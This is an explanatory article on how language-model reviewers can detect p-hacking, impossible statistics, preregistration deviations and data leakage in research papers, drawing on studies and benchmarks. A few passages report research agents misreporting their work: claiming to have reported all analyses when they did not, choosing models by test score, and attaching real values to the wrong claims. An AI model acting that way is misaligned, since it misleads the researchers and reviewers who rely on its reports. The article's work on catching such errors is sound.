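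Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a study of answer keys written by language models. Models reviewing a key caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can challenge a listed answer directly, but to find a missing one it has to work out the full set again. A model can at least attempt that for an answer key by using the question, but it cannot work out from a finished paper every test that a team ran, because that depends on what happened in the laboratory.

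### The p-curve

P-hacking can also leave statistical traces across many papers. The p-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons proposed in 2014, is the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. An analyst takes the p-value for the main hypothesis of each study, keeps those below 0.05, and counts how many fall between 0 and 0.01, between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on.

If there is no effect and each team ran one planned test, the curve is flat. A p-value of 0.01 or less occurs 1% of the time, one of 0.02 or less occurs 2% of the time, and so on. Each of the five bands therefore holds a fifth of the significant results. If there is a real effect, very small p-values are more common, so the curve is high on the left and falls towards 0.05.

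P-hacking can produce the opposite slope. If an analyst starts at p = 0.08 and drops a few participants at a time until the result is significant, each step changes the p-value only slightly, so the final value will often be just under 0.05. Many such studies would produce a curve that rises towards 0.05.

However, other ways of p-hacking produce p-value distributions with other shapes. The table gives the expected share of significant p-values in the lowest and highest bands, calculated for independent tests. A simple two-sided test would detect the real effect used in the table 80% of the time.

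| How the significant results arose | Below 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, one planned test | 20% | 20% |
| Real effect, one planned test | 74% | 3% |
| No effect, new outcomes tested until one is significant | 20% | 20% |
| No effect, smallest p-value of 20 tests | 28% | 13% |
| No effect, smallest p-value of 100 tests | 64% | 1% |

Teams that test one outcome after another and stop at the first significant result produce a flat p-curve, just as honest teams do when they study an effect that doesn't exist. Teams that run 100 tests and report only the smallest p-value produce a curve much like that of a real effect. Research agents can try 100 analyses in minutes. Correlation between the tests makes the distortion smaller than in the table, but a steep p-curve is still weak evidence of a real effect when agents search this widely.

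A literature that mixes real effects with p-hacked ones can still have a p-curve that falls from left to right, so that shape does not rule out p-hacking in any single paper. Bruns and Ioannidis showed in 2016 that in observational research, where nobody assigns the treatment, an uncontrolled confounder can create the same shape as a real effect. The analyst must also decide which p-value in each paper tests the main hypothesis, and that choice is itself a forking path. In 2025, Morey and Davis-Stober argued that the p-curve's formal tests lack basic properties that a statistical test should have, and advised against using them.

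A p-curve is almost useless for a single paper with one main result, because one p-value doesn't form a distribution. A p-value of 0.045 is a little suspicious, but studies of real effects also produce such values without p-hacking.

A paper that reports several independent experiments gives a reviewer more evidence. Suppose all four experiments in a paper have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. With the real effect in the table, about 8% of significant results fall in that range, so all four would fall there in about 1 in 25,000 sets of four significant results. If there were no effect and each significant result came from one planned test, this would happen in about 1 in 40 sets. The pattern is good evidence that the paper does not report four well-powered tests of a real effect. It doesn't show which analysis the authors changed, or whether they instead left out experiments that failed.

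### Comparing a paper with its registered plan

A preregistration is a dated public record of what researchers plan to do, usually including their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and main analysis. It lists what the study should contain, which the paper does not, so the reviewer can check whether each registered outcome is in the paper.

Studies often deviate from their preregistered plans. Of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers, only 15 had fully followed their plan, according to an analysis described in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Reviewers often don't check the plans. A survey published in 2013 found that 34.3% of responding medical journal reviewers had examined a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), who cite the survey in *RegCheck*, attribute the lack of checking to the labour involved and have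 built a tool to reduce it.

A RegCheck user first chooses what to compare, such as the primary outcome or the exclusion criteria. The software splits the plan and the paper into short passages and retrieves those most relevant to each item, using similarity of meaning and keywords. A language model then reads the retrieved passages with some surrounding text and returns one of three verdicts: deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. The model judges each item in a separate call, so a mistake about the hypotheses doesn't influence its verdict on the analysis. The report shows the exact passages so a person can check the verdict.

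Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The registered primary outcome is the average change in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over time. The trial's paper instead reports the share of patients who ended below 7.0%, without mentioning the switch. A reader concerned about p-hacking needs to know about this change, because dividing patients at a cut-off gives researchers another way to find significance. But the outcome would look ordinary to someone who saw only the paper.

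The comparison also shows that the exclusion rule changed, with the minimum kidney function raised from 30 to 45 mL/min, and that the trial enrolled 212 of its planned 300 patients. Enrolment fell short for an innocent reason, slow recruitment, which the authors disclose. A deviation is therefore a reason to look closer rather than proof of p-hacking. The tool found no mention of body weight, a registered secondary outcome, and returned "insufficient evidence" because the result might be in a supplement it had not received.

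The accuracy of such comparisons is still uncertain. Cummins and colleagues report that RegCheck caught deviations that their own team members had missed, but as of July 2026 they had no formal error rates and advised users to verify every verdict. They plan to compare its verdicts with those of human raters and to test it on artificial pairs of plans and papers with planted inconsistencies. Human ratings are an imperfect standard because experts disagree about what counts as a deviation. They agree more easily about a swapped sample size than about a slightly narrower hypothesis.

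Even a perfect comparison between a paper and its registered plan helps only if the plan is specific and was written before the results were known. Many registrations are too vague to contradict. Almost any analysis fits a promise to "control for relevant covariates", for example. A team could also run twenty analyses on a public dataset, register the one that worked and then publish a paper that matches the registration. The likelihood ratio would again be close to 1, or a reader could wrongly trust the result more because of the match.

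That risk is greatest where data are quick to produce, as when a language model labels texts for a study. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register their analysis and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where the claimed effect did not exist. Configurations that pushed the result past a preset threshold on one model failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other. The remedy works because the model did not exist when the researchers made their choices, so it does not carry over to a study of an old, fixed dataset.

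### What a reviewer can find and what it can only ask

A reviewer model that has only the paper can find p-hacking that the authors describe, a main outcome that changes between the methods and the results, and a suspicious run of p-values across several experiments. If it also has a registered plan, it can find outcomes that the authors dropped or replaced and exclusion rules that they changed. In each case, it can point to a specific passage that the authors can respond to.

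An unexplained cut-off or a missing statement about other measures is a reason to question the authors, but not to accuse them. The question should be one they can answer with evidence, because authors who are asked "Was there p-hacking?" can simply say no. A better question is "How many outcomes did you measure, and what is the result without the age exclusion?", which they can answer by giving a number and rerunning the analysis.

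A paper may show no sign of dropped tests or of choices made after seeing the data, so a reviewer can only ask the same questions about every paper. Editors should keep these standard questions separate from flags. Otherwise, a reviewer model that asks them about every paper will seem to detect every case of p-hacking.

The answers need checking too, because a research agent can write that it reported all its analyses even if it didn't. To check this, a reviewer needs the agent's logs.

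## Implausible effects and impossible numbers

P-hacking can leave a paper looking sound, but other flaws produce impossible numbers. A study's sample size, design and measurements limit which results are possible, so a reviewer can sometimes prove a result wrong without seeing the data.

### Four arithmetic checks

Suppose 25 people each give a film a whole-number rating from 1 to 7. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44, and a total of 87 gives 3.48. If a paper reports 3.47, it contains an error, perhaps in the average or the number of people.

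Nicholas Brown and James Heathers devised this check and call it the GRIM test. With 25 people, an average can end in only 25 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so the test catches about three quarters of averages whose decimals are wrong at random. With 100 people or more, any pair can occur and the test catches nothing. It also does not apply to quantities like weight, which need not be whole numbers.

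Confidence intervals allow a similar check, because their width depends on the sample size. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, use the example of an analyst who studies 2,400 customer accounts and estimates that 75% of customers stay, with a 95% interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. For a simple random sample from a large population, the calculation is:

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points

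expected width = 2 × 1.96 × 0.88 ≈ 3.5 points

The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, about 58 times too narrow. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

Some p-values are impossible too. In a permutation test, a researcher shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one. The real arrangement counts as one of the possibilities, so with 999 shuffles:

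p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (1 + 999)

A permutation test with 999 shuffles gives a p-value of at least 1/1,000, even if no shuffle matches the real difference, so a paper that reports p = 0.0002 from such a test contains an error. Small experiments also have a minimum p-value that running more shuffles cannot lower. If a company advertises in 7 of 14 regions, there are only 3,432 ways to choose the seven, so p cannot fall below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

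Correlations have a ceiling, which comes from measurement error. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then on average:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so two measures with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 should not correlate above √0.56, or about 0.75. This ceiling is less strict than the other limits because reliabilities are only estimates, and the correlation in a small sample can exceed the ceiling by chance.

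### Statcheck and the dispute over its errors

Programs checked reported statistics well before language models could. The best known is statcheck, which Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used to recompute more than 250,000 p-values for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. Statcheck searches an article for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The test statistic (2.0) and the degrees of freedom (28, which depends on the sample size) together determine the p-value, so the program can calculate it and compare it with the reported one.

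Statcheck accepts the reported "p < .05" in this example, even though the p-value comes to 0.055, because the authors may have rounded t. Any t from 1.95 to 2.05 would appear as 2.0, and the matching p-values run from 0.0498 to 0.0613, so the reported result could be correct.

About half of the articles with results that statcheck could read contained at least one inconsistent p-value. One in eight contained an inconsistency that changed whether a result was significant.

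Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, objected that the program flags correct results. Researchers sometimes raise a p-value to allow for multiple tests or for data that violate an assumption. One common correction shrinks the degrees of freedom, but researchers customarily report the original ones next to the corrected p-value. Statcheck then flags a mismatch, yet it would pass a result where the researcher wrongly skipped the correction. In one of Schmidt's own papers, 4 of statcheck's 18 flags were real errors, and in another, 1 of 17 was. Both papers used such a correction, so they are not typical.

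Statcheck's creators replied in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They reported a detection rate of 85.3% to 100%, depending on the settings, and a false-alarm rate of 4% or less. They conceded that corrections were more common than they had first estimated, but found that this did not explain the high error rate in psychology. Schmidt calculated a detection rate of only 52% from their data.

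The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The data covered 1,120 tests, of which statcheck could read 685. If it caught 29 of the 34 errors among those, its detection rate was 85.3%. If the 435 unread tests contained errors at the same rate, it missed about 22 more, so it caught 29 of about 56 errors, or 52%. The lower figure is the relevant one for deciding how much to trust a clean statcheck report.

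Statcheck can miss results because of small differences in format. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, found that it overlooked results with a semicolon in place of a comma and treated many statistics it did not recognize as chi-square tests. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) applied statcheck to security research and included a plan to check the program's output by hand.

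Language models can help find the numbers to be checked. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, used a language model to extract the numbers and a program to do the arithmetic. The combination found 98.4% of the tests in articles whose web versions contained all the results. A similar script for the GRIM test worked poorly. The average, sample size and type of data often appear in different parts of a paper, and the model often could not tell whether the test applied.

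### The same flaw, alone and among other sources

Language models can also do these checks without a separate program, but whether they do depends heavily on the task. In June 2026, Pradhan and Goley tested six models on three invented workplace scenarios: customer retention at a company seeking venture capital, the return on a marketing campaign, and the prevalence of a disease. In each scenario, an analyst sends a message with an estimate and a short account of the method, and in some versions the statistics are impossible.

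Pradhan and Goley first showed each model only the analyst's message and asked it to review the claim for statistical issues. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw.

| Model | Impossibly narrow interval (venture capital) | P-value below the permutation floor (marketing) | Correlation of 0.97 (public health) |
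|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 97% | 0% | 75% |

The low scores for the p-value may partly reflect the wording of the message. It describes an experiment in 14 regions with 60,000 users, but mentions neither a permutation test nor a split of seven regions against seven. A reviewer has to assume both for the floor on the p-value to apply.

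In the main experiment, the same message appeared in a group chat with estimates from three other sources, such as a senior colleague and an outside institution. The model had to give its own best estimate, and nobody asked it to check the statistics. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with an index:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

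A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's number. In one trial, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%, with an interval only 0.06 points wide. Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, then settled on an estimate of 52% to 55%, an influence score of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a description of a sensible method moved the models' answers most of the way towards the analyst's number. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should count for no more than no statistics.

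The 74% is an average, and results differed by scenario. In the venture capital scenario, an analyst who reported the impossible interval had about as much influence on Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as one who gave no statistics, so these models did discount the flaw that was easiest to see. In public health, every model gave the impossible correlation more influence than the valid one, although five of the six had usually identified the problem in isolation. This is the clearest case of models failing to apply an ability they have. In marketing, the models had rarely found the flaw even in isolation.

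Numbers can also shift a model's estimate even if the model doesn't treat them as credible, so the researchers ran a version in which the models only named the source they would rely on most. The models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst made a bare claim with no account of the method.

Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the reasoning of the five models whose reasoning was available, including its own. The models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials and the other two flaws in at most about 6%. When they questioned the interval, they still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three quarters of cases. A human annotator disagreed with the classification of whether a model had questioned the source in 19 of 100 trials.

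### Suspicion without calculation

Pradhan and Goley then added instructions to the group-chat task. A general request to evaluate the sources critically changed almost nothing. A request to check that the statistics were consistent and a checklist naming the kinds of flaw in the experiment each had more effect. The checklist is not a realistic remedy, because whoever writes it has to know in advance what is wrong. The table shows the analyst's influence without instructions and with the checklist.

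| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

Every model that trusted the impossible statistics noticeably less after the instructions also trusted the valid ones less. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions made the models more suspicious in general, not better at telling the two apart. A model can follow an instruction to be careful without calculating anything, by marking down every claim that contains a number. To mark down only the impossible claims, it has to work out how wide an interval should be, or how high a correlation can go, and compare that with the message.

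Their conclusion seems too strong for the top three models in the table. With the checklist, Opus 4.5 cut the influence of impossible statistics by 0.39 and that of valid ones by 0.18. GPT-5.4 cut them by 0.22 and 0.04. These models became more suspicious overall, but also better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones. The other three did not, and two of them gave the impossible statistics more weight than before.

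To find out why the numbers had so little effect, the researchers used probes on the two open models, Qwen and OLMo. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's internal activations. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, and scored it by how often it ranked an example with the property above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

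While the models weighed the four sources, probes for whether the analyst's method suited the task scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, but probes for whether the numbers were valid scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing. The validity probes scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the analyst's message alone. In Qwen, the researchers also scrambled the analyst's words and restored them one layer at a time, and found that valid and impossible statistics affected the estimate in almost the same way.

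Pradhan and Goley suggest that this comes from training. Published statistics are almost always consistent, so a model learns to associate technical language with good evidence but has few chances to learn that numbers can be wrong.

The probe scores of 0.87 and 0.88 count a probe as successful even when it gets the answers backwards, as the probes trained on public health did. The models also kept some trace of the flaw in the group chat. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested only on the venture capital scenario could separate the impossible interval from the valid one almost perfectly. But the models lacked a general signal for invalid numbers that worked for intervals, p-values and correlations alike.

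The experiments cover short messages, not papers, and all six models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. They still suggest having a reviewer model check each claim separately, as a precaution, before asking it to weigh the evidence as a whole.

### A program and a model on the same tables

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATest, a tool that uses a language model to turn a claim into a precise test. The model specifies which table cells to compare, how to compare them and for which cases. Ordinary code then runs the test.

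One paper it checked stated that a method trained 8.4 times faster than a rival, but the training times in the paper's tables were 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because the printed times put the ratio between 8.660 and 8.662, and only ratios between 8.35 and 8.45 round to 8.4. The paper's authors confirmed the error, and a second paper's authors confirmed a similar one.

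He and colleagues compared the program with a language model, gpt-6-luna, in October 2026. They planted 553 faults in the results tables of two papers. Each fault made a stated comparison false. The program and the model received the same numbers and precise statement of the claim. A second version of the model could also use a calculator. Some altered tables produced identical inputs, which left 504 distinct cases.

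| Measure | Program | Model | Model with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 553 of 553 | 342 of 553 | 319 of 553 |
| Correct verdicts | 504 of 504 | 458 of 504 | 385 of 504 |
| False alarms on valid claims | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Average time per check | 1.7 seconds | 15.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The model did better than its 62% detection rate suggests, because in 127 of its 211 misses it correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different comparison from the one with the planted fault. Other misses were plain mistakes, such as accepting that 84.75 at least matches 84.77. But the verdicts are a poor measure of skill, since 485 of the 504 claims were false and rejecting every claim would have been right 96% of the time.

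The model was also inconsistent. Over five runs, it gave the same verdict every time on 396 of the 504 cases without a calculator, but on only 259 when one was available. The experiment doesn't show whether a calculator helps, because the model used it in only 44 of its first runs, and 37 of those stopped at a limit on input length.

The program's perfect score depends on having the right test. Each fault reversed a comparison that the test already specified, so working code should find every fault. Writing the tests was much harder. When a language model tried to write them for 243 claims from 33 research projects, only 54 claims got a test that was faithful to the claim and connected to the evidence. Most of the others needed a different kind of verification, such as a mathematical proof.

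Of those 54 claims, 32 passed, 8 failed and 14 were undecided. Four of the failures came from the papers or their released data. The other four came from converting the papers into a format the program could read, which had, for example, swapped two column headings. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check the original paper before accusing its authors.

Rounding accounted for half of the undecided cases. One paper reported a gain of 21.8 points, from 57.3 to 79.1. Each score could be off by up to 0.05, so the difference could be off by up to 0.1, and readers cannot confirm the gain to one decimal place from the table.

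A number can pass every such check and still be attached to the wrong claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) deals with research agents that make this error with real values from their own output. Statcheck and the GRIM test can miss it because they only check whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other. A program that only confirms that a value appears somewhere in the output would miss it too. To catch the error, a checker has to trace the value to the run that produced it.

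### Surprising results

An impossible result is wrong in any field, but a surprising one can be true. Smokers get lung cancer at more than ten times the rate of people who have never smoked, and a reviewer that rejected all very large effects would have rejected this finding.

The correlation in the public health scenario falls between the two. Pradhan and Goley call 0.97 impossible because they estimate that measurement error limits the correlation between wastewater readings and clinical data to about 0.75. But they also put the highest published correlations at about 0.87, which would be impossible too if the limit were exact. A correlation of 0.97 needs an explanation, but a reviewer can't rule it out as firmly as an average of 3.47 from 25 ratings.

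How far to believe a surprising result depends on how precise the study is and what the reviewer already knows. In an invented example, a study finds that a text message raises voter turnout by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 8. Suppose that the true effects of such messages follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best estimate of the true effect is then:

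20 × 2² / (2² + 8²) ≈ 1.2 points

The result is statistically significant, but most of it is probably noise. A reviewer who thought effects typically varied by 10 points would get about 12 instead of 1.2, so the verdict depends heavily on knowledge that is not in the paper. If the standard error were 0.5, noise could not explain the result under either assumption, so either the effect would have to be real or the study biased.

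A reviewer model should therefore report impossible and surprising results differently. For an impossible number, it can give the calculation that rules it out, which anyone can repeat. For a surprising number, it should cite the earlier results it is comparing the number with, because its knowledge of the field may be wrong. It can then suggest what to check. When a machine learning model scores far above all earlier ones, for example, one of the first things to check for is data leakage.

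## Data leakage and invalid comparisons in machine learning experiments

Data leakage usually inflates a test score, but the inflated score is still a possible number, so arithmetic checks like the GRIM test cannot catch it. A reviewer has to work out from the description of the experiment whether the test data were new to the model. Comparisons between methods need the same scrutiny, because every reported number can be correct even if one method had an unfair advantage.

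### How leakage happens and what a paper shows

The simplest form of leakage is overlap between the training and test data. If a dataset contains the same photograph twice, a random split can put one copy in each set, and the model's test score then includes an image it was trained on.

Preprocessing can also leak information. Suppose a researcher measures 10,000 genes in 100 patients and keeps the 20 that best separate the sick from the healthy. With so many genes, some will separate the two groups by chance. If the researcher picks them using all 100 patients and only then sets some aside for testing, a model that uses those genes will do well on the test patients even if no gene is related to the disease. *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* mentions a similar problem in brain imaging, where some researchers condensed their variables across the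 whole dataset before splitting it.

When a dataset has several records per person, splitting it by record tests the model on people who also appear in its training data. Similarly, randomly splitting records from several years can train a model on 2024 data and then test it on 2023 data.

Researchers can also leak information by using the test set to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 models that would each be right 80% of the time on new data, and score them on the same 500 test examples. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 83% if their errors are independent. Reporting only that score is the machine learning version of p-hacking, and Luo and colleagues found that AI scientist systems do it. The usual safeguard is to choose the model using a separate portion of the data, called a validation set.

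| Form of leakage | Possible sign in the paper |
|---|---|
| Overlapping training and test data | No separate test set, or no mention of removing duplicates |
| Preprocessing fitted on all data | The authors prepare the data before splitting them |
| Several records per person | Far more records than people, and no split by person |
| Future information | A random split of data that cover several years |
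| Model selection on the test set | No validation set, or a statement that the authors kept the model with the best test score |

Often a paper has none of these signs. Some political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four papers that made this comparison. One team filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one used variables that were proxies for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and found that the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. They conclude that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

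Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy is a form with 21 questions, in which authors explain why their model is free of each kind of leakage. A reviewer model could check the answers for gaps. But authors can still answer wrongly, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that verifying the answers requires an analysis that others can reproduce.

### How common leakage is

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, down from 329 in the 2022 preprint. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review on the list, about legal research, found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

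The survey collects reviews by people who went looking for errors. Those reviews are not a representative sample of research, so the survey does not give an overall rate of errors. It also misses some errors because most of the reviews covered only the papers, not the code.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in 57% of the papers it examined on the security of language models. Researchers in this field may not be able to rule out leakage even in their own work, because they rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on. In one test in the paper, commercial models were asked to reproduce commit messages from a public dataset. None of them reproduced any, but a model could still benefit from text that it can't recite.

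### Six models review one paper

Sometimes the paper does contain enough information. *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation based on Deep Learning*, by Liu and Szirányi (2021), describes a drone that recognises ten body gestures, so that people can call for help by waving. Six members of the laboratory performed the gestures. Software reduced the video to the positions of 18 points on the body, from which a neural network learned to tell the gestures apart. Liu and Szirányi used 90% of the 9,869 samples for training and 10% for testing, and reported 99.47% accuracy on the training data and 99.09% on the test data.

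A rescue drone has to recognise gestures by strangers, so the test set should contain people who are not in the training set. The paper does not describe how its authors made the 90/10 split. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, points out that six people cannot be divided 90 to 10. Holding out one person would normally put about 17% of the data in the test set, so the authors probably split individual samples, which would put the same people in both sets. Varga calls the overlap mathematically unavoidable. That is slightly too strong, because one person could have contributed only a tenth of the samples, but splitting by sample is by far the most likely explanation.

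Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, then gave the paper to six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5. Each model worked separately and saw no earlier criticism of the paper. In the results, dated April 2026, all six concluded that the evaluation suffered from leakage, mainly because the training and test sets contained data from the same people. They also found it suspicious that training and test accuracy rose almost together and that the network rarely confused one gesture with another.

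The models flagged another leak much less consistently, even though the paper states it outright. Liu and Szirányi say they kept the version of the network with the highest test accuracy, and only GLM-5 objected. This choice probably inflated the score much less than having the same people in the training and test data did, but it is a textbook error.

The reviews also contained mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the paper's authors "state they used a simple 90/10 random split", but the paper never describes its split as random; the model inferred it. Kimi 2.5 counted 8,869 samples and GLM-5 about 9,669. These mistakes don't undermine the main finding, but an author could use them to dismiss the review.

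This case shows that models available in early 2026 could recognise a common kind of leakage from a paper's text and figures. It can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because Varga tested only one paper, or a false-alarm rate, because that paper was flawed. Varga asked each model whether the procedure was "free from data leakage", so a model that answers "no" about every paper would have done just as well. Varga also told each model to examine the split, the accuracy curves and the table of confusions.

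The six models' agreement is also weaker evidence than six separate discoveries would be, because they all answered the same leading question and probably learned about leakage from much the same literature. A better test would add a version of the paper in which the authors held out whole people, and count how many models still alleged leakage. Varga also did not retrain the network with whole people held out, so nobody knows how far its accuracy would fall.

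### How Tampered ML pairs sound and flawed designs

Tampered ML, the October 2026 benchmark by Ebadian and colleagues, includes a sound counterpart for every flawed design. The pairs come from 981 papers from 2024 to 2026 that three leading machine learning conferences selected for talks or special recognition. For each experiment, a language model listed the details the paper gave and marked the rest as unspecified. It then turned the list into a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long.

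Next, the model planned one flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. The median edit changed 2% of the text, or about 20 words. Language models then confirmed that the edit departed from the published experiment, that no single way of running the experiment could fit both versions, and that a reader could find the flaw without the original paper. They also rejected edits whose wording revealed which version had been altered. The final benchmark has 1,858 pairs.

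Few of the planted flaws are leakage. The largest category, at 20.5%, is confounded comparisons, in which something besides the method under test also changes. If a new training method also gets a larger dataset, for example, the experiment can't show which of the two improved the score. Other flaws give one method an unfair advantage, such as more tuning than the method it is compared with. *questionable practices ml*, an online list of such tricks, calls this "baseline nerfing". In some pairs, the metric does not measure what the claim is about, or the experiment leaves out the situation in which the method should help.

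Leakage makes up 2.8% of the pairs, or about 52. A score of 80% on 52 pairs would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the benchmark can measure detection of invalid comparisons much more precisely than detection of leakage.

### The effect of order

Claude Opus 5's score of 77.9% counts only the pairs it got right in both orders. When each order counts separately, the two strongest models, Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, were right 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

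The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 43%. For another 871 pairs, or 47%, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. This could mean that the model was guessing, so Ebadian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the reasoning behind each correct answer with the description of the planted flaw. In 801 of the 871 cases, Opus 4.6 had identified the altered detail and correctly explained why it was a problem, but it chose the flawed design when the order was reversed.

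Models that were right in only one order were usually right when the sound design came first. The researchers have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how a model judges the sound one. Even on pairs they got right in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second.

### Noticing a flaw and excusing it

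The models' reasoning shows how they raised valid objections and then dismissed them. In one pair, the flawed design excluded failed cases when calculating a win rate. A model called this a red flag when the two designs were presented in one order and a perfect solution when the order was reversed. In the case where a model excused a leak because the proposal disclosed it, the sound version did not specify the procedure.

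A comparison can be unfair even if a paper describes it in detail, discloses it openly and follows standard practice in its field. These qualities are still reasonable to value, because a detailed method is easier to reproduce and an unusual procedure deserves a second look. Some models also repeated the flawed proposal's justification for its own design as if it were independent evidence. One misquoted the published paper from memory and chose the flawed design because it matched the misquotation.

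The researchers tested hints on 896 pairs of designs that at least one of three strong models had failed. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and naming the category of the flaw brought the largest further improvement.

Under the ordinary prompt, the model has to judge which design is more sound, and it can list several strengths and weaknesses of each but weigh them badly. A model told that the flaw is an unfair comparison can skip that weighing and look for the version in which one method has an advantage. Giving the model separate critiques of both designs, with the objections sorted by severity, also helped, even though the prompt did not say that either design had been altered. This supports the view that weighing objections is a large part of the difficulty.

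Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers chose the pairs, because a model that failed a pair through bad luck would often do better on a second try with the same prompt. That would not explain why naming the category helped more than saying only that there was a flaw.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which flaw a new paper contains, but a user could ask a reviewer model about each category in turn. Tampered ML does not show how many false alarms this would cause, because every pair contains a flaw. A model predisposed to report leakage may also report it in sound designs, which is the main doubt about the gesture-recognition result too.

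### Judging one design at a time

To see how models do without a sound version for comparison, Ebadian and colleagues asked them to rate each design in 1,000 of the pairs separately, on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions reserved the lowest scores for fundamentally broken designs and gave data leakage as an example. Each model rated each design three times, and its judgment of a pair counted as correct if the sound version had the higher average.

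Opus 5 did best with 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 67.6%. Opus 5's result is best compared with the score of at least 86% it got when each order counted separately, because guessing would score 50% on both measures. Every model did worse than when it saw both designs, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Scoring guides written for each pair did not eliminate the difference.

Even the 68.8% figure measures only how often the model scores the sound version of a proposal above the flawed one, not how often it detects a flaw. A pair counts as correct if the sound version gets 81 and the flawed one 80, although a reviewer would accept both at those scores. To accept or reject a single proposal, a reviewer also needs a cut-off that works across different experiments, and finding one is probably harder than ranking two versions of the same experiment.

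More reasoning improved accuracy when models saw both designs, with smaller gains at the highest settings. Using a better model helped more than adding reasoning. Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most of the other models at their best, so these scores may not hold for newer models.

### How the benchmark affects the scores

Removing the pairs that several models had already solved lowers the scores, because the remaining pairs are harder than the original set. Scores fall most for the models used for filtering and for any others that do well on the same pairs, so the filtering can also exaggerate the gap between older and newer models.

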